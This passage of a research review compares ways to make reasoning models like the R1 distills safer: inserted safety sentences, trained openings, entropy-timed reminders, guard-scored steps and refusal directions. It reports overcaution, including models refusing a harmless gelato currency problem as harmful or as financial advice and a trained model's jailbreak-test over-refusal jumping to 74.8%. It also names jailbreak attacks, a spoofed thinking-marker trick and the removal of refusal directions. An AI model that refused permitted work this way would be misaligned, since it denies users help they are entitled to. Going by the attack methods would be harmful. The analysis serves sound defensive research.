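| R1-7B | 65.3 / 45.3 | 47.3 / 4.3 | 40.8 / 15.2 | 64.7 / 18.5 |
| R1-8B | 62.7 / 36.8 | 57.2 / 4.1 | 36.6 / 10.2 | 62.2 / 15.3 |
| R1-14B | 75.6 / 32.9 | 45.5 / 4.3 | 47.0 / 5.0 | 76.1 / 13.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.9 / 25.9 | 55.2 / 3.0 | 49.9 / 4.5 | 74.1 / 11.8 |

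ZeroThink is the safest option for every model but usually causes a large drop in accuracy on hard mathematics. R1-14B solved 21 of the 30 AIME problems with normal thinking (70.0%), 4 with ZeroThink (13.3%) and 22 with the inserted sentence (73.3%). The inserted sentence reduced harm by 55% to 60% on the four larger models, but by only 29% on R1-1.5B. On those four larger models, it left roughly three to four times as much harm as ZeroThink and lowered the average reasoning score by about a point or less.

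LessThink has little advantage over ZeroThink. It was less safe on all five models, and its reasoning scores were lower on three and only slightly higher on the other two.

R1-8B is an exception to the large drop in reasoning scores under ZeroThink, since it still solved 12 AIME problems and lost only 5.5 points on average. ZeroThink cut R1-7B's average time for the three reasoning tests from 1,529 seconds to 464, but R1-8B's time hardly changed (3,087 seconds with thinking and 3,023 without). R1-8B was evidently still writing at length, so it had probably moved its working from the trace into the answer, which an empty trace does not prevent. With LessThink, which inserts a canned sentence saying that the model can answer without much thought, R1-8B's average time fell to 968 seconds and its reasoning score to 36.6.

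The inserted sentence is the best default of the three for a model that handles both hard problems and harmful requests. ZeroThink would suit a service that never needs long reasoning, or one that can detect harmful requests in advance and switch thinking off only for those.

### Openings that declare harm or refuse

Jeung and colleagues trained two blunter alternatives into R1-8B with the same settings. CautionPath opens with "I think it's a harmful request", and RefusalPath opens with a statement that the model can't answer for safety reasons.

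| Trained opening | BeaverTails harm (%) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.2 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 90.4 |
| SafePath | 7.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 |
| CautionPath | 2.7 | 30.0 | 41.4 | 47.6 |
| RefusalPath | 2.0 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 75.8 |

CautionPath and RefusalPath, the blunter openings, cut harm to less than half of SafePath's level. But the model solved 214 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems with CautionPath and 73 fewer with RefusalPath.

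In one published example, a problem about the price of gelato requires the model to convert a million lire into dollars. The CautionPath model calls this a harmful request and declines to help. The RefusalPath model writes its refusal sentence, mentions the risk of financial loss, and says it must avoid giving financial advice. Training was supposed to make the models write these openings for harmful requests, but they also write them for ordinary math problems, where each opening leads the model to refuse.

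SafePath's sentence also appears on harmless requests, and the model begins its reasoning trace on the gelato problem with it. The sentence suits harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the model can continue with the problem. The softer wording may therefore help mainly because it does less damage when the model uses it by mistake.

The reasoning is still damaged in this example, which Jeung and colleagues present as a success. In the trace after the safety sentence, the model recommends consulting a reliable financial institution, then assumes a rate of 1,000 lire to the dollar and arrives at $1,000. In its final answer, it starts again from the gelato prices, finds the right rate of 800 lire and gives the correct total of $1,250. A detour like this could prevent the model from solving a harder problem, where the answer depends on the working in the trace, and this may partly explain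 why the MATH500 score fell.

With AltTrain, a model can explicitly judge a request harmful or harmless, but CautionPath allows only one verdict. A fairer test of explicit wording would also include "I think it's a harmless request" in the mathematics training examples.

### The start of the trace or the end

Jeung and colleagues also tried inserting the reminder "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety" at the end of the untrained models' traces. Harm scores on StrongReject were lower with the sentence at the start than with the late reminder, by 30.4 points on R1-7B and 18.1 points on R1-8B.

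Adding these gaps to the scores in the first table gives about 45% for the late reminder on R1-7B and 28% on R1-8B, compared with 49.2% and 37.3% for the unchanged models. A reminder at the end therefore had little effect on R1-7B and about a third of the early sentence's effect on R1-8B.

By the end of the trace, the model has often planned its answer, so a late reminder has to overturn that plan. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is largely predictable before any visible thinking. But the wording changed along with the position. "Lastly" presents safety as a final item to tick off, and a stronger late sentence might have worked better. Inserting identical words at several points would isolate the effect of position.

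*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, a later paper, offers some support for this. Its method, SafeThink, monitors the reasoning trace and inserts a brief safety reminder when the reasoning turns harmful. It needed the reminders only near the beginning of the trace.

### When the trained sentence comes back

Training teaches the model to write the safety sentence once, at the start, but the trained R1-8B often repeats it. Jeung and colleagues counted an average of 0.22 occurrences per MATH500 problem, 1.71 per StrongReject request and more than 8 per request under PAIR, an automated jailbreak attack. They think the model returns to the sentence whenever its reasoning drifts towards harm, and their project page calls the repetition "emergent behavior".

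The counts show that the sentence depends on the request. It appears in at most 22% of the mathematics solutions, so the model hasn't simply learned to open every trace with it. The counts also show that training changed more of the trace than its opening. This could partly explain why the trained version is safer than the inserted one, which adds the sentence only once.

Two effects together could make the model repeat the sentence many times without detecting any drift. Training made the sentence more likely when the context contains a harmful request, and that request stays in the context throughout the trace. Language models also tend to repeat text they have already written.

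In the published PAIR example, the request is for an essay on how race-based discrimination benefits society. The trace contains the safety sentence, followed by a remark that anyone unsure about sharing something should think twice. A few lines later it repeats both almost word for word, and the answer then repeats them again. The trace never discusses discrimination, and nothing in it seems about to turn harmful before the safety sentence returns, so a model stuck in a loop would produce much the same text.

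The average for PAIR is also hard to compare with the others. PAIR can try up to three times on each request, and the paper doesn't specify whether the count covers one response or all of them. The counts are not adjusted for length either, and longer outputs have more room for repeats.

The repeats may still make answers safer. One direct test would be to block the sentence after its first appearance and measure whether the answers become more harmful. Another would be to insert the sentence into the untrained model at the points where the trained one repeats it. Without such a test, the repetition is weak evidence that the model is deliberating again. Ri and colleagues found that existing safety interventions suppress the few signs of deliberation that models had, which is evidence against that interpretation.

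### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

The May 2025 version of the SafePath paper doesn't measure over-refusal. It lists XSTest in its references but reports no results on it. Its tests on harmless requests cover mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, where few questions sound dangerous. A model could do well on these tests and still refuse many of XSTest's safe questions.

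The training also does nothing to discourage such refusals. R1-7B was trained only on harmful requests, and R1-8B's harmless examples were all mathematics, so neither model's training data included a harmless request that resembled a harmful one. Yang and colleagues found that R1-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 74.8% after training, even though the safety sentence isn't itself a refusal. A general tendency not to answer therefore explains much of the trained model's 0.0% score on StrongReject.

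## Writing safety instructions into the trace while the model thinks

One version of SafePath inserts the same sentence at the start of every trace. Because this needs no training, an operator can easily change the wording, move the sentence later in the trace, or insert it only when some signal suggests that the model needs it.

### An instruction in the prompt, the trace or both

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* appeared in March 2025, two months before SafePath, and treats insertion as a general way to control a reasoning model. At each step i, a function reads the request x and the trace so far, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁. It either does nothing or returns a replacement for the whole trace so far:

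intervene(x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) = no change, or a new partial trace r̃

The function can therefore delete or rewrite earlier thoughts as well as add new ones. The researchers mostly used the simpler trigger version, which adds a prepared cue only when the trace ends in a specified string. In the main experiments, that string is the marker that opens the thinking, so the cue always comes first.

The clearest test of whether instructions work better in the trace than in the prompt used IFEval, a set of about 500 requests unrelated to safety. The requests contain rules that a program can check, such as avoiding commas in an itinerary. GPT-4o turned each rule into a short reminder, which the researchers placed in the prompt, in the trace or in both. The figures are the percentage of answers that followed every rule.

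| Place of the reminder | Reminder for the itinerary | R1-7B | R1-32B | R1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 55.1 | 70.4 | 79.9 |
| Prompt | "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." | 61.0 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Trace | "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." | 61.0 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Both | Both sentences | 62.8 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

Most of the gain comes from repeating the rule rather than from placing it in the trace. Moving the reminder from the prompt to the trace made no difference for R1-7B, improved R1-32B's results by about ten requests, and worsened R1-70B's by about nine.

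The position of the reminder mattered more when two instructions conflicted. In the SEP test, the model has to process a document containing a planted instruction that it should ignore. R1-32B ignored the planted instruction 34.8% of the time. A reminder in the prompt raised this to 46.2%, a cue in the trace to 50.2%, and both together to 66.4%. The quality of its work on the task itself barely changed.

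### Refusals on XSTest and SORRY-Bench

For safety, the researchers inserted "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." This sentence doesn't mention harm or refusal, but it closely matches the opening of the safety prompt Meta published with Llama 2, so the R1 models may have seen similar words alongside refusals in their training data.

They tested the cue on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and a partial refusal counted as wrong for both kinds of question. Without the cue, R1-7B, R1-14B and R1-32B complied with almost every safe question but fully refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe ones. The cue raised refusals of unsafe questions by up to 40.0 points. Full compliance with safe questions fell by less than 2 points on R1-14B and R1-32B, and by more on R1-7B and R1-8B.

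On a model like R1-32B, those changes mean about 80 more correct refusals and fewer than five extra failures on safe questions. So the cue helps the larger models tell unsafe questions from safe ones, but it still left more than a third of the unsafe questions without a full refusal. The best combination for R1-32B added a prompt telling the model to put safety before helpfulness. With that combination, the model refused about 75% of unsafe questions and complied with about 95% of safe ones.

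SORRY-Bench has 450 unsafe requests, ten in each of 45 categories. The cue raised the refusal rate on these requests by up to 26.9 points. When the cue was combined with Llama 2's full safety prompt, R1-32B refused about 87% of them, nearly 20 points more than with the prompt alone. SORRY-Bench contains no harmless requests, so these results can't show whether over-refusal rose too.

The cue adds less to models that are already safer. On XSTest, it raised the refusal rate for unsafe questions by about 10 points on QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, but by only 3 to 5 points on a version of R1-32B trained on STAR-1. On SORRY-Bench, the STAR-1 version gained at most 1.8 points.

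A longer cue was also tested, which mentions harmful content and instructs the model to check how dangerous the request is. Compared with the short cue, it raised R1-32B's refusals of unsafe XSTest questions by about 10 points but cut compliance with safe ones by more than 10. That is roughly 20 more correct refusals and at least 25 more failures on safe questions, so the extra wording only made the model more reluctant to answer.

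Changing "I am" to "You are" in the fixed sentence made little difference, moving results on XSTest by less than 3 points. In one trace the model began with "You can't comply with this request" and then switched to the first person on its own. A variant that used more compute, in which a second language model rewrote the trace to make it safer, did worse than the fixed sentence in most comparisons.

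None of these safety tests measured mathematical performance. In a separate experiment, inserting a cue to solve problems without thinking too much shortened R1-14B's traces on 500 mathematics problems by 24%, while accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. So an inserted sentence doesn't have to damage reasoning, though this one was unrelated to safety.

### Why the start worked best

SafePath compared an early reminder with a late one, but the two differed in wording as well as position. The Thinking Intervention experiments kept the wording the same and inserted it at the beginning, middle or end of R1-32B's trace. With a safety reminder in the prompt as well, the early cue gave about 70% refusal of unsafe XSTest questions and 96% compliance with safe ones, while later cues gave about 50% refusal and 98% compliance. The early cue therefore led to roughly 380 right decisions out of 450, compared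 with 345 for the later ones, so it improved the model's decisions overall as well as making it refuse more often. On SORRY-Bench, moving the cue later lowered refusals by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run.

To explain why a safety cue can work better in the trace than in the prompt, the researchers looked at attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier token. They asked R1-14B how people made Molotov cocktails. When they added "You are a safe assistant." after the question, the model wrote a long trace and explained the method. When they instead began the trace with "I am a safe assistant.", it refused within a few lines. In the model's last layer, later tokens gave much more weight to the sentence in the trace than to the one in the prompt.

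This is weak evidence for the explanation because it comes from a single request and the two traces have very different lengths. In a three-sentence trace, the safety sentence is close to every later token and there is little other text to attend to, so it would probably get a large share of the attention whether or not it caused the refusal.

### Typing the thinking marker into the prompt

All these experiments need control over the trace, which most hosted services don't give their customers. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang tried to get around this by putting the marker that opens the thinking into the user's message:

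message = request + thinking marker + safety sentence

The added text says that the model will first check whether the input is safe and refuse immediately if it isn't. Yang expects the model to treat everything after the marker as its own thinking and continue from there.

The table gives the harmful-compliance rate on AdvBench under the four jailbreak methods from Yang's comparison of thinking modes. Each cell lists the rate with no defence, then with the marker and safety sentence, then with a plain request at the start of the prompt to "output a safe answer".

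| Model | GCG (%) | ICA (%) | AutoDAN (%) | Virtual Context (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.2 / 11.5 / 39.5 | 97.3 / 52.0 / 73.5 | 97.1 / 97.0 / 58.0 | 82.7 / 8.3 / 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 / 0.0 / 1.5 | 55.2 / 1.0 / 9.0 | 98.1 / 73.0 / 70.5 | 13.1 / 0.8 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 40.2 / 0.0 / 21.5 | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| R1-8B | 39.0 / 1.0 / 6.0 | 43.5 / 1.5 / 17.0 | 58.6 / 12.5 / 43.0 | 29.4 / 3.3 / 0.0 |
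| DeepSeek-R1, hosted | 14.8 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 9.2 / 0.0 | 70.8 / 0.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.8 |

The method works very well on the larger models and against most attacks. It failed against AutoDAN on the smallest Qwen3 models, but only on AdvBench. On HarmBench, it cut AutoDAN's success rate against Qwen3-0.6B from 97.1% to 33.3%. It is unclear why the results on the two test sets differ so much.

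It is also unclear how much the marker contributes. Yang's safety sentence tells the model to check the request and refuse, while the plain request only asks for a safe answer, so the wording could explain the difference in their results. On the three hosted services that Yang tested (Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek), each defence cut harmful compliance to 1.7% or less in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the marker would have added almost nothing for their customers. Testing the same safety sentence in the prompt with and without the marker would settle the question.

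Yang also searched the traces for phrases that show an explicit safety check. With the added text, these phrases appeared in 69% of traces from the Qwen3 models, 55% from the hosted models and 35% from the small R1 models. Without it, they appeared in less than 0.5%, so the instruction did affect the reasoning of many models. But Yang tested the method only on harmful requests, and an explicit promise to refuse could easily raise over-refusal, as the longer Thinking Intervention cue did.

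The defence also depends on a security weakness: the service must treat a marker typed by a user as real. An attacker can use the same weakness to insert a promise to help, and Virtual Context, one of the four attacks in the table, works in much this way. A careful provider would strip such markers from users' messages, which would reduce the defence to an ordinary instruction in the prompt.

### Waiting for the model to commit itself

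The start of the trace isn't the best place for every cue. In *ReasoningGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a strongly worded reminder to be responsible, which includes the question "should I even be answering this?" With the cue at the start of R1-8B's trace, the two F1 scores they report on XSTest were only 0.37 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect. With the cue after the first sentence, the scores were 0.95 and 0.84, but the model complied with many more harmful requests on SORRY-Bench.

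Their method, ReasoningGuard, looks for a better moment to insert the cue by finding a token that draws unusually high attention from the tokens just after it. They take this as a sign that the model has finished restating the request and is starting to work on it. ReasoningGuard inserts the cue there, samples several continuations and keeps the one that attends most to the cue. This kept most of the early cue's safety benefit and gave XSTest scores of 0.89 and 0.81.

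The Thinking Intervention result is compatible with this if the best position depends on the wording. A mild sentence has to come first to have enough influence, but a sentence that questions whether to answer at all can, if it comes first, push the model into refusing before it has worked out what the user wants.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, use the model's confidence to decide when to insert a safety instruction. They first studied how R1-7B's traces become safe without an inserted instruction. They gave the model the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, kept 87 usable responses and split each trace into paragraphs. GPT-4.1 labelled each paragraph as questioning (the model raises the possibility that the content is unsafe), safe (it refuses or steers away from harm), harmful (it explores or assists the request) or neutral.

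| Final answer | Traces | Questioning | Safe | Harmful | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 49 | 69 (15%) | 100 (22%) | 177 (39%) | 110 (24%) |
| Unsafe | 38 | 23 (4%) | 28 (5%) | 421 (80%) | 51 (10%) |

Questioning paragraphs were much more common before safe answers, and were more likely than any other kind to be followed immediately by a safe paragraph. Kim and colleagues conclude that such questions steer the model towards refusal. The counts can't establish that, because an obviously harmful request could prompt both the question and the refusal. They also describe questioning as nearly absent from unsafe responses, which is too strong given 23 such paragraphs in 38 traces.

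They then measured the model's uncertainty just before each paragraph, using the entropy of the next token:

H = −∑ᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. H is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. H averaged 1.30 before questioning paragraphs and between 1.45 and 1.55 before other kinds of paragraph. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a course, and argue that questioning is most needed at that point.

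A simpler explanation for the low entropy is that questioning paragraphs often begin with "Wait". If the model is very likely to write "Wait" next, entropy will be low because a question is coming, however committed the model is to its plan.

SafeRemind, the resulting method, uses a simple rule:

1. Each time the model finishes a line of its trace, compute H for the next token.
2. If H is below 0.5 and the software hasn't yet added a reminder, insert one.
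3. Let the model continue to the end of its trace and answer.

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 80% and 20%. That is well below the averages above, so the rule selects points where the model is unusually confident. The reminder contains a question about whether the request is potentially harmful and a list of 14 kinds of content that the model must not provide. It ends with a warning that adding a disclaimer may not be enough, which addresses the most common form of self-jailbreak that Mao and colleagues found.

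### What SafeRemind gains from its timing

On R1-7B, SafeRemind cut the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe from 47% to 10% on JBB-Behaviors and from 55% to 9.5% on HarmBench. On R1-8B, the share fell from 33% to 2% on JBB-Behaviors and from 42.5% to 5% on HarmBench. Part of this drop may come from overlap between the cue and the judge, because the reminder's list of harms closely follows Llama Guard's 14 categories. But the gain isn't only an effect of the judge, since the share of JBB-Behaviors answers containing a refusal phrase also rose on R1-7B, from 52% to 82%.

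Kim and colleagues also inserted the reminder at fixed positions in R1-7B's prompt, trace or answer. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the number of correct decisions on 100 JBB-Behaviors requests and 100 safe XSTest questions.

| Place of the reminder | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless refused (%) | MATH500 | Right out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 | 4.4 | 88.4 | 149 |
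| Prompt | 14 | 29.2 | 63.2 | 157 |
| Trace, fixed position | 0 | 31.6 | 79.6 | 168 |
| Answer | 1 | 23.6 | 74.4 | 175 |
| Trace, when entropy is low | 10 | 19.2 | 86.2 | 171 |

Inserting the safety instruction when entropy is low, rather than at a fixed position in the trace, lets through more harmful answers but causes fewer refusals of harmless questions, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The main benefit is in mathematics, where SafeRemind solved 33 more of the 500 problems. On GPQA it scored 37.4, against 39.9 for the unchanged model.

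The timing doesn't improve the decisions much, plausibly because entropy doesn't directly measure harm. A model can be just as confident about a recipe as about a phishing email. The main results don't include how often the rule fires on mathematics and on harmful requests, so the smaller loss in mathematics could be because the reminder appears less often there or because it does less damage when it comes later.

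The over-refusal figures are probably too high for every position. Kim and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical". One XSTest prompt is about what kind of drug crack is, and a good answer would probably mention that it is illegal. The reminder makes such remarks more likely, so some of the rise from 4.4% to 19.2% may come from answers that discuss the law and still help the user.

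SafeRemind has two settings that trade safety against over-refusal. Raising the entropy threshold increased refusals of safe XSTest questions to 27.2%. Allowing four reminders per trace raised the share of safe answers on JBB-Behaviors from 90% to 97%, but also increased over-refusal to 24.4%. When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, only 68% of its answers were safe, much worse than with the fixed text, because its reminders tended to be ambiguous.

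With SafeRemind, between 88% and 97% of R1-7B's answers were safe under four jailbreak methods. But most of these attacks were not a hard test, since three of the four left even the undefended model with a higher share of safe answers than it had on plain requests. Only AutoDAN lowered that share, from 53% to 44%. Ri and colleagues later found that on newer models, inserted cues, including SafeRemind, either had little effect or increased over-refusal.

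### Scoring each step for safety

SafeThink, which *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* introduced in February 2026, uses a signal that does depend on harm. A second model, called a safety reward model, reads the request x and the trace up to and including the latest step, z₁ … zₜ, and gives them a score:

rₜ = R(x, z₁ … zₜ), scaled to run from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe)

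The software keeps the step if rₜ is at or above a threshold τ. Otherwise, it discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again. The researchers mainly used Llama Guard 3 for scoring, with τ = 0.

To choose the phrase, the researchers had GPT-4 read unsafe traces and propose short corrections, then measured how often each correction led to a safe next step and how much it changed the model's next-step probabilities. "Wait, think again" had little effect, so the word "safely" seems to matter more than the interruption. Without a phrase, even the best of 20 resampled steps from the unchanged model stayed below the threshold on average, whereas two samples were enough with the phrase.

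SafeThink aims for a safety score that reaches the threshold τ = 0 and doesn't try to maximise it, because higher scores brought little benefit. The researchers generated 20 responses to each of 500 jailbreak prompts and had GPT-4 judge them. The share of safe responses rose steeply as the score approached zero, then levelled off at about 90%. The plateau implies that about one in ten responses above the threshold was still unsafe.

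Making the threshold τ stricter by raising it from 0 to 0.3 improved safety only slightly and lowered accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, from 65.0% to 61.4% for the model R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1. At 0.3, the monitor flags borderline steps in harmless problems, and the reminders interrupt the reasoning.

All the tested models accept images as well as text, and some of the attacks hide the harmful request inside a picture. The researchers sampled three responses to each attack and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the trace or answer of any of the three. The table averages the results for five models.

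| Method | Successful attacks (%) | MathVista accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| ZeroThink | 31.1 | 54.4 |
| LessThink | 31.8 | 53.0 |
| SafePath's inserted sentence | 31.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeThink | 5.3 | 63.5 |

SafeThink is far ahead on safety and loses almost no accuracy. In one of its largest improvements, it cut LlamaV-o1's attack success rate from 63.3% to 5.7% on JailbreakV-28K, a set of text jailbreaks paired with images. With Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as the scorer, the final rate was 4.8%, so the method doesn't depend on a particular guard model.

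The comparison favors SafeThink, though, because none of the other methods uses a guard model. An operator who can detect an unsafe step could simply stop the model and send a standard refusal. Testing that baseline would show how much the phrase adds to the detection. Unlike a forced refusal, the phrase probably lets the model continue with a harmless task after a false alarm. MathVista contains few questions that sound dangerous, so we can't infer much from it about how often false alarms would happen on a benchmark like XSTest.

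To find out how long monitoring has to last, the researchers allowed reminders only in the first m steps. In three combinations of model and test set, the attack success rate fell steeply within the first three steps, often within two, and then changed little. Later steps mostly stayed safe without reminders. The experiment shows that early reminders are enough, but it did not test reminders given only in later steps, so it cannot show whether those would fail. The comparison of positions in Thinking Intervention is better evidence on that point.

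### What the operator needs

| Method | Access required | Second model | Reported delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Intervention | Start of the trace | No | Negligible |
| Yang's marker in the prompt | A service that accepts the marker from users | No | Not measured |
| ReasoningGuard | Trace and attention weights | No | About 9% on R1-8B |
| SafeRemind | Trace and next-token probabilities | No | Described as none |
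| SafeThink | Trace, one step at a time | Yes | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per request |

Thinking Intervention is by far the easiest to run, since the software only has to write a sentence before the model starts. SafeRemind adds little computation because the model already calculates next-token probabilities, but the software has to check them at every line break and be able to interrupt the model. ReasoningGuard needs attention weights, which fast inference software usually doesn't store, so an operator might lose some speed beyond the reported 9%.

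SafeThink adds 1% to 7% to the normal response time. That figure comes from jailbreak prompts, where a successful intervention often ends in a short refusal, and the shorter response would mask some of the time spent on scoring. A long harmless trace has more steps to score and no early refusal to offset them. The extra memory may be a bigger problem than the delay. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, so running it beside a 7B reasoning model roughly doubles the memory needed for weights. Providers that run a guard model on their answers already use most of that extra memory.

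## Shrinking the safety cue to a single token

The inserted cues so far range from SafePath's eight tokens to a reminder that lists 14 kinds of harm. In *First Token Matters* (September 2026), Yang and colleagues cut the cue to the single word "Safety", then replaced that word with an artificial token that they trained. They chose the first position because of what they measured inside the R1 models as the models started writing.

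### Measuring refusal inside the model

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer builds on. Earlier research found that refusal corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of hidden states, so moving a hidden state along it makes the model more likely to refuse. Yang and colleagues studied the R1 models using refusal directions from ordinary chat models, which refuse harmful requests reliably. They paired R1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and R1-7B and R1-14B with the Qwen2.5 chat models of the same sizes.

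They found the directions in three steps:

1. They had a language model turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with as few changes as possible. A tutorial on making a bomb, for example, became a tutorial on building a model.
2. They compared how the chat model processed the two versions, and estimated how much each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) affected the choice between "Sure" and "I" as the first word of the answer. "I" usually begins "I'm sorry". They kept the 200 most influential heads.
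3. They switched those heads off and measured how the hidden states for harmful prompts changed. In each layer, they subtracted the change inherited from the layer before. The opposite of what remained is that layer's refusal direction, v.

The refusal strength at token t is then an average over the model's L layers:

S(t) = (1/L) × ∑ₗ h(l, t) · v(l)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state in layer l, and the dot product measures how far it points along the refusal direction.

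To check that the directions from the chat models carry over to the R1 models, they added the directions to the R1 models' hidden states or subtracted them. On JBB-Behaviors, adding the directions cut R1-8B's harmful compliance from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%. For R1-7B, adding them cut the rate from 59% to 27%, and subtracting them raised it to 87%. The R1 models therefore still respond to much the same refusal signal as the chat models.

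### The drop at the first token

The two models in a pair have fairly similar refusal strengths while reading a harmful request. At the first token they write, the chat model's strength stays high, but the R1 model's drops sharply. Yang and colleagues call this drop "onset refusal collapse." They think the R1 models still detect the danger but lose the refusal signal as they begin to reason.

They measured how much the gap between the two models widens at that point:

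G(t) = S_chat(t) − S_R1(t)

R = (G(0) − G(−1)) / (average size of the four strengths)

Token 0 is the first token the model writes, and token −1 is the last token of the prompt. An R of 100% means the gap grew by the typical size of the signal. On 100 harmful prompts, R averaged 189% for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and 20% for R1-7B.

R1-7B fulfils more harmful requests than R1-8B, so the size of the drop doesn't correspond to how unsafe a model is. The low figure may be partly due to a mismatch between the models compared, because DeepSeek built R1-7B on a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 but the comparison uses the general chat model.

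The drop may also be largely due to the models' different first words, since the hidden state at a token depends heavily on what that token is. The chat model typically starts a refusal with "I", while the R1 models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright". R1-8B's refusal strength also falls at the first token of harmless requests, where there is nothing to refuse, which fits this explanation. Giving both models the same first word and measuring again would test it.

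The R1 models also write "Okay" before traces that end in a refusal, so the word doesn't determine whether a model refuses. This is consistent with what Ri and colleagues found on newer models.

Yang and colleagues trace the "Okay" to the wording of the task. They estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the first word of the response. In the R1 model, the top instruction word (such as "write" or "tutorial") had about 3.4 times the influence of the top harmful word, compared with about 2 times in the chat model. But they measured influence towards "Okay" in the R1 model and towards "Sorry" in the chat model. A word like "bomb" naturally makes "Sorry" more likely, so the method may have produced part of this difference.

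*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a drop in a different place. It used a classifier to estimate from the hidden states how likely a model was to refuse, and found that in poorly aligned reasoning models this score falls steeply over the last few tokens of the thinking. Safer models, including Phi and a thinking version of Qwen3, had little or no such drop. Both findings could be right, since a model might lose the signal at the start, regain it while reasoning and lose it again at the end. But the closing tokens, like the opening "Okay", are nearly the same for every request, so either drop could partly reflect a switch to routine text.

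### One word instead of eight

A stronger test is to change the first token and see whether the answers change. Yang and colleagues forced R1-7B and R1-8B to begin with safety cues of one to eight tokens, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers to StrongReject's 313 requests. They also tried using no cue text and instead adding the refusal directions to the hidden states at the first token only. A small neural network set the strength of this addition.

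| Forced opening | Tokens | R1-7B (%) | R1-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 49.20 | 37.38 |
| Safety | 1 | 20.13 | 4.47 |
| Safety first | 2 | 22.68 | 3.83 |
| Safety first. | 3 | 25.88 | 3.51 |
| Think safety first. | 4 | 27.80 | 8.31 |
| Please think safety first. | 5 | 15.65 | 7.35 |
| Let's think safety first. | 6 | 25.88 | 9.90 |
| Let's think about safety. | 7 | 19.81 | 7.67 |
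| Let's think about safety first. | 8 | 24.60 | 10.54 |
| Refusal directions added | – | 15.02 | 7.35 |

With the single word "Safety", R1-8B fulfilled 14 of the harmful requests instead of 117, and R1-7B fulfilled 63 instead of 154. On R1-8B, the three shortest cues all did better than the five longest, and SafePath's full sentence did worst. On R1-7B, results showed no clear trend with cue length.

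This is good evidence that the first token affects the outcome, but weaker evidence that the drop in refusal strength causes the failures. "Safety" still prevented 91 of R1-7B's 154 failures, even though that model has a much smaller drop than R1-8B.

The test also covers only harmful requests. A model that begins with "Safety" might refuse more requests of every kind, as R1-8B did when Jeung and colleagues trained it to open with a declaration of harm. Running the one-word cue on XSTest would show whether it is better than the sentence or just makes the model refuse more often.

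### Whether the meaning does the work

These results rule out the simplest explanation of why SafePath's sentence works, that the model follows an instruction to think about safety. The word "Safety" contains no instruction and works at least as well. Small changes in wording can also have larger effects than their meaning would explain. Putting "Please" in front of "think safety first" adds nothing about harm, yet it cut R1-7B's failures from 87 to 49.

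It is harder to tell whether the cue's topic matters, because every cue in the test mentions safety. Each cue also stops the model from writing "Okay", which might help on its own. Yang and colleagues didn't test a neutral word, such as "Weather", which would separate the two effects.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They studied the base version of Olmo-3-7B, a model without chat or reasoning training, and fixed the first few tokens of its responses. On the unsafe XSTest questions, 42.4% of responses were harmful when they began with "Okay" and a comma, but only 0.2% were harmful when they began with a full stop, two line breaks and then "Okay". The word is the same in both cases, so its meaning can't explain the difference.

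They argue that a cue's effect comes from the text that followed it in training. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's training data. To test the idea, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and retrained the model on it. When forced to open with "Chicken" (again after a full stop and two line breaks), the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. The retrained model scored 38.3% with the original "Okay" cue.

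The retraining experiment shows that an arbitrary word can become a cue for reasoning. It tested mathematics, not refusal, but the same process could explain why "Safety" works. In ordinary text, a passage that opens with "Safety" probably continues with warnings and precautions. The word's meaning would then matter indirectly, because words with related meanings tend to come before similar text.

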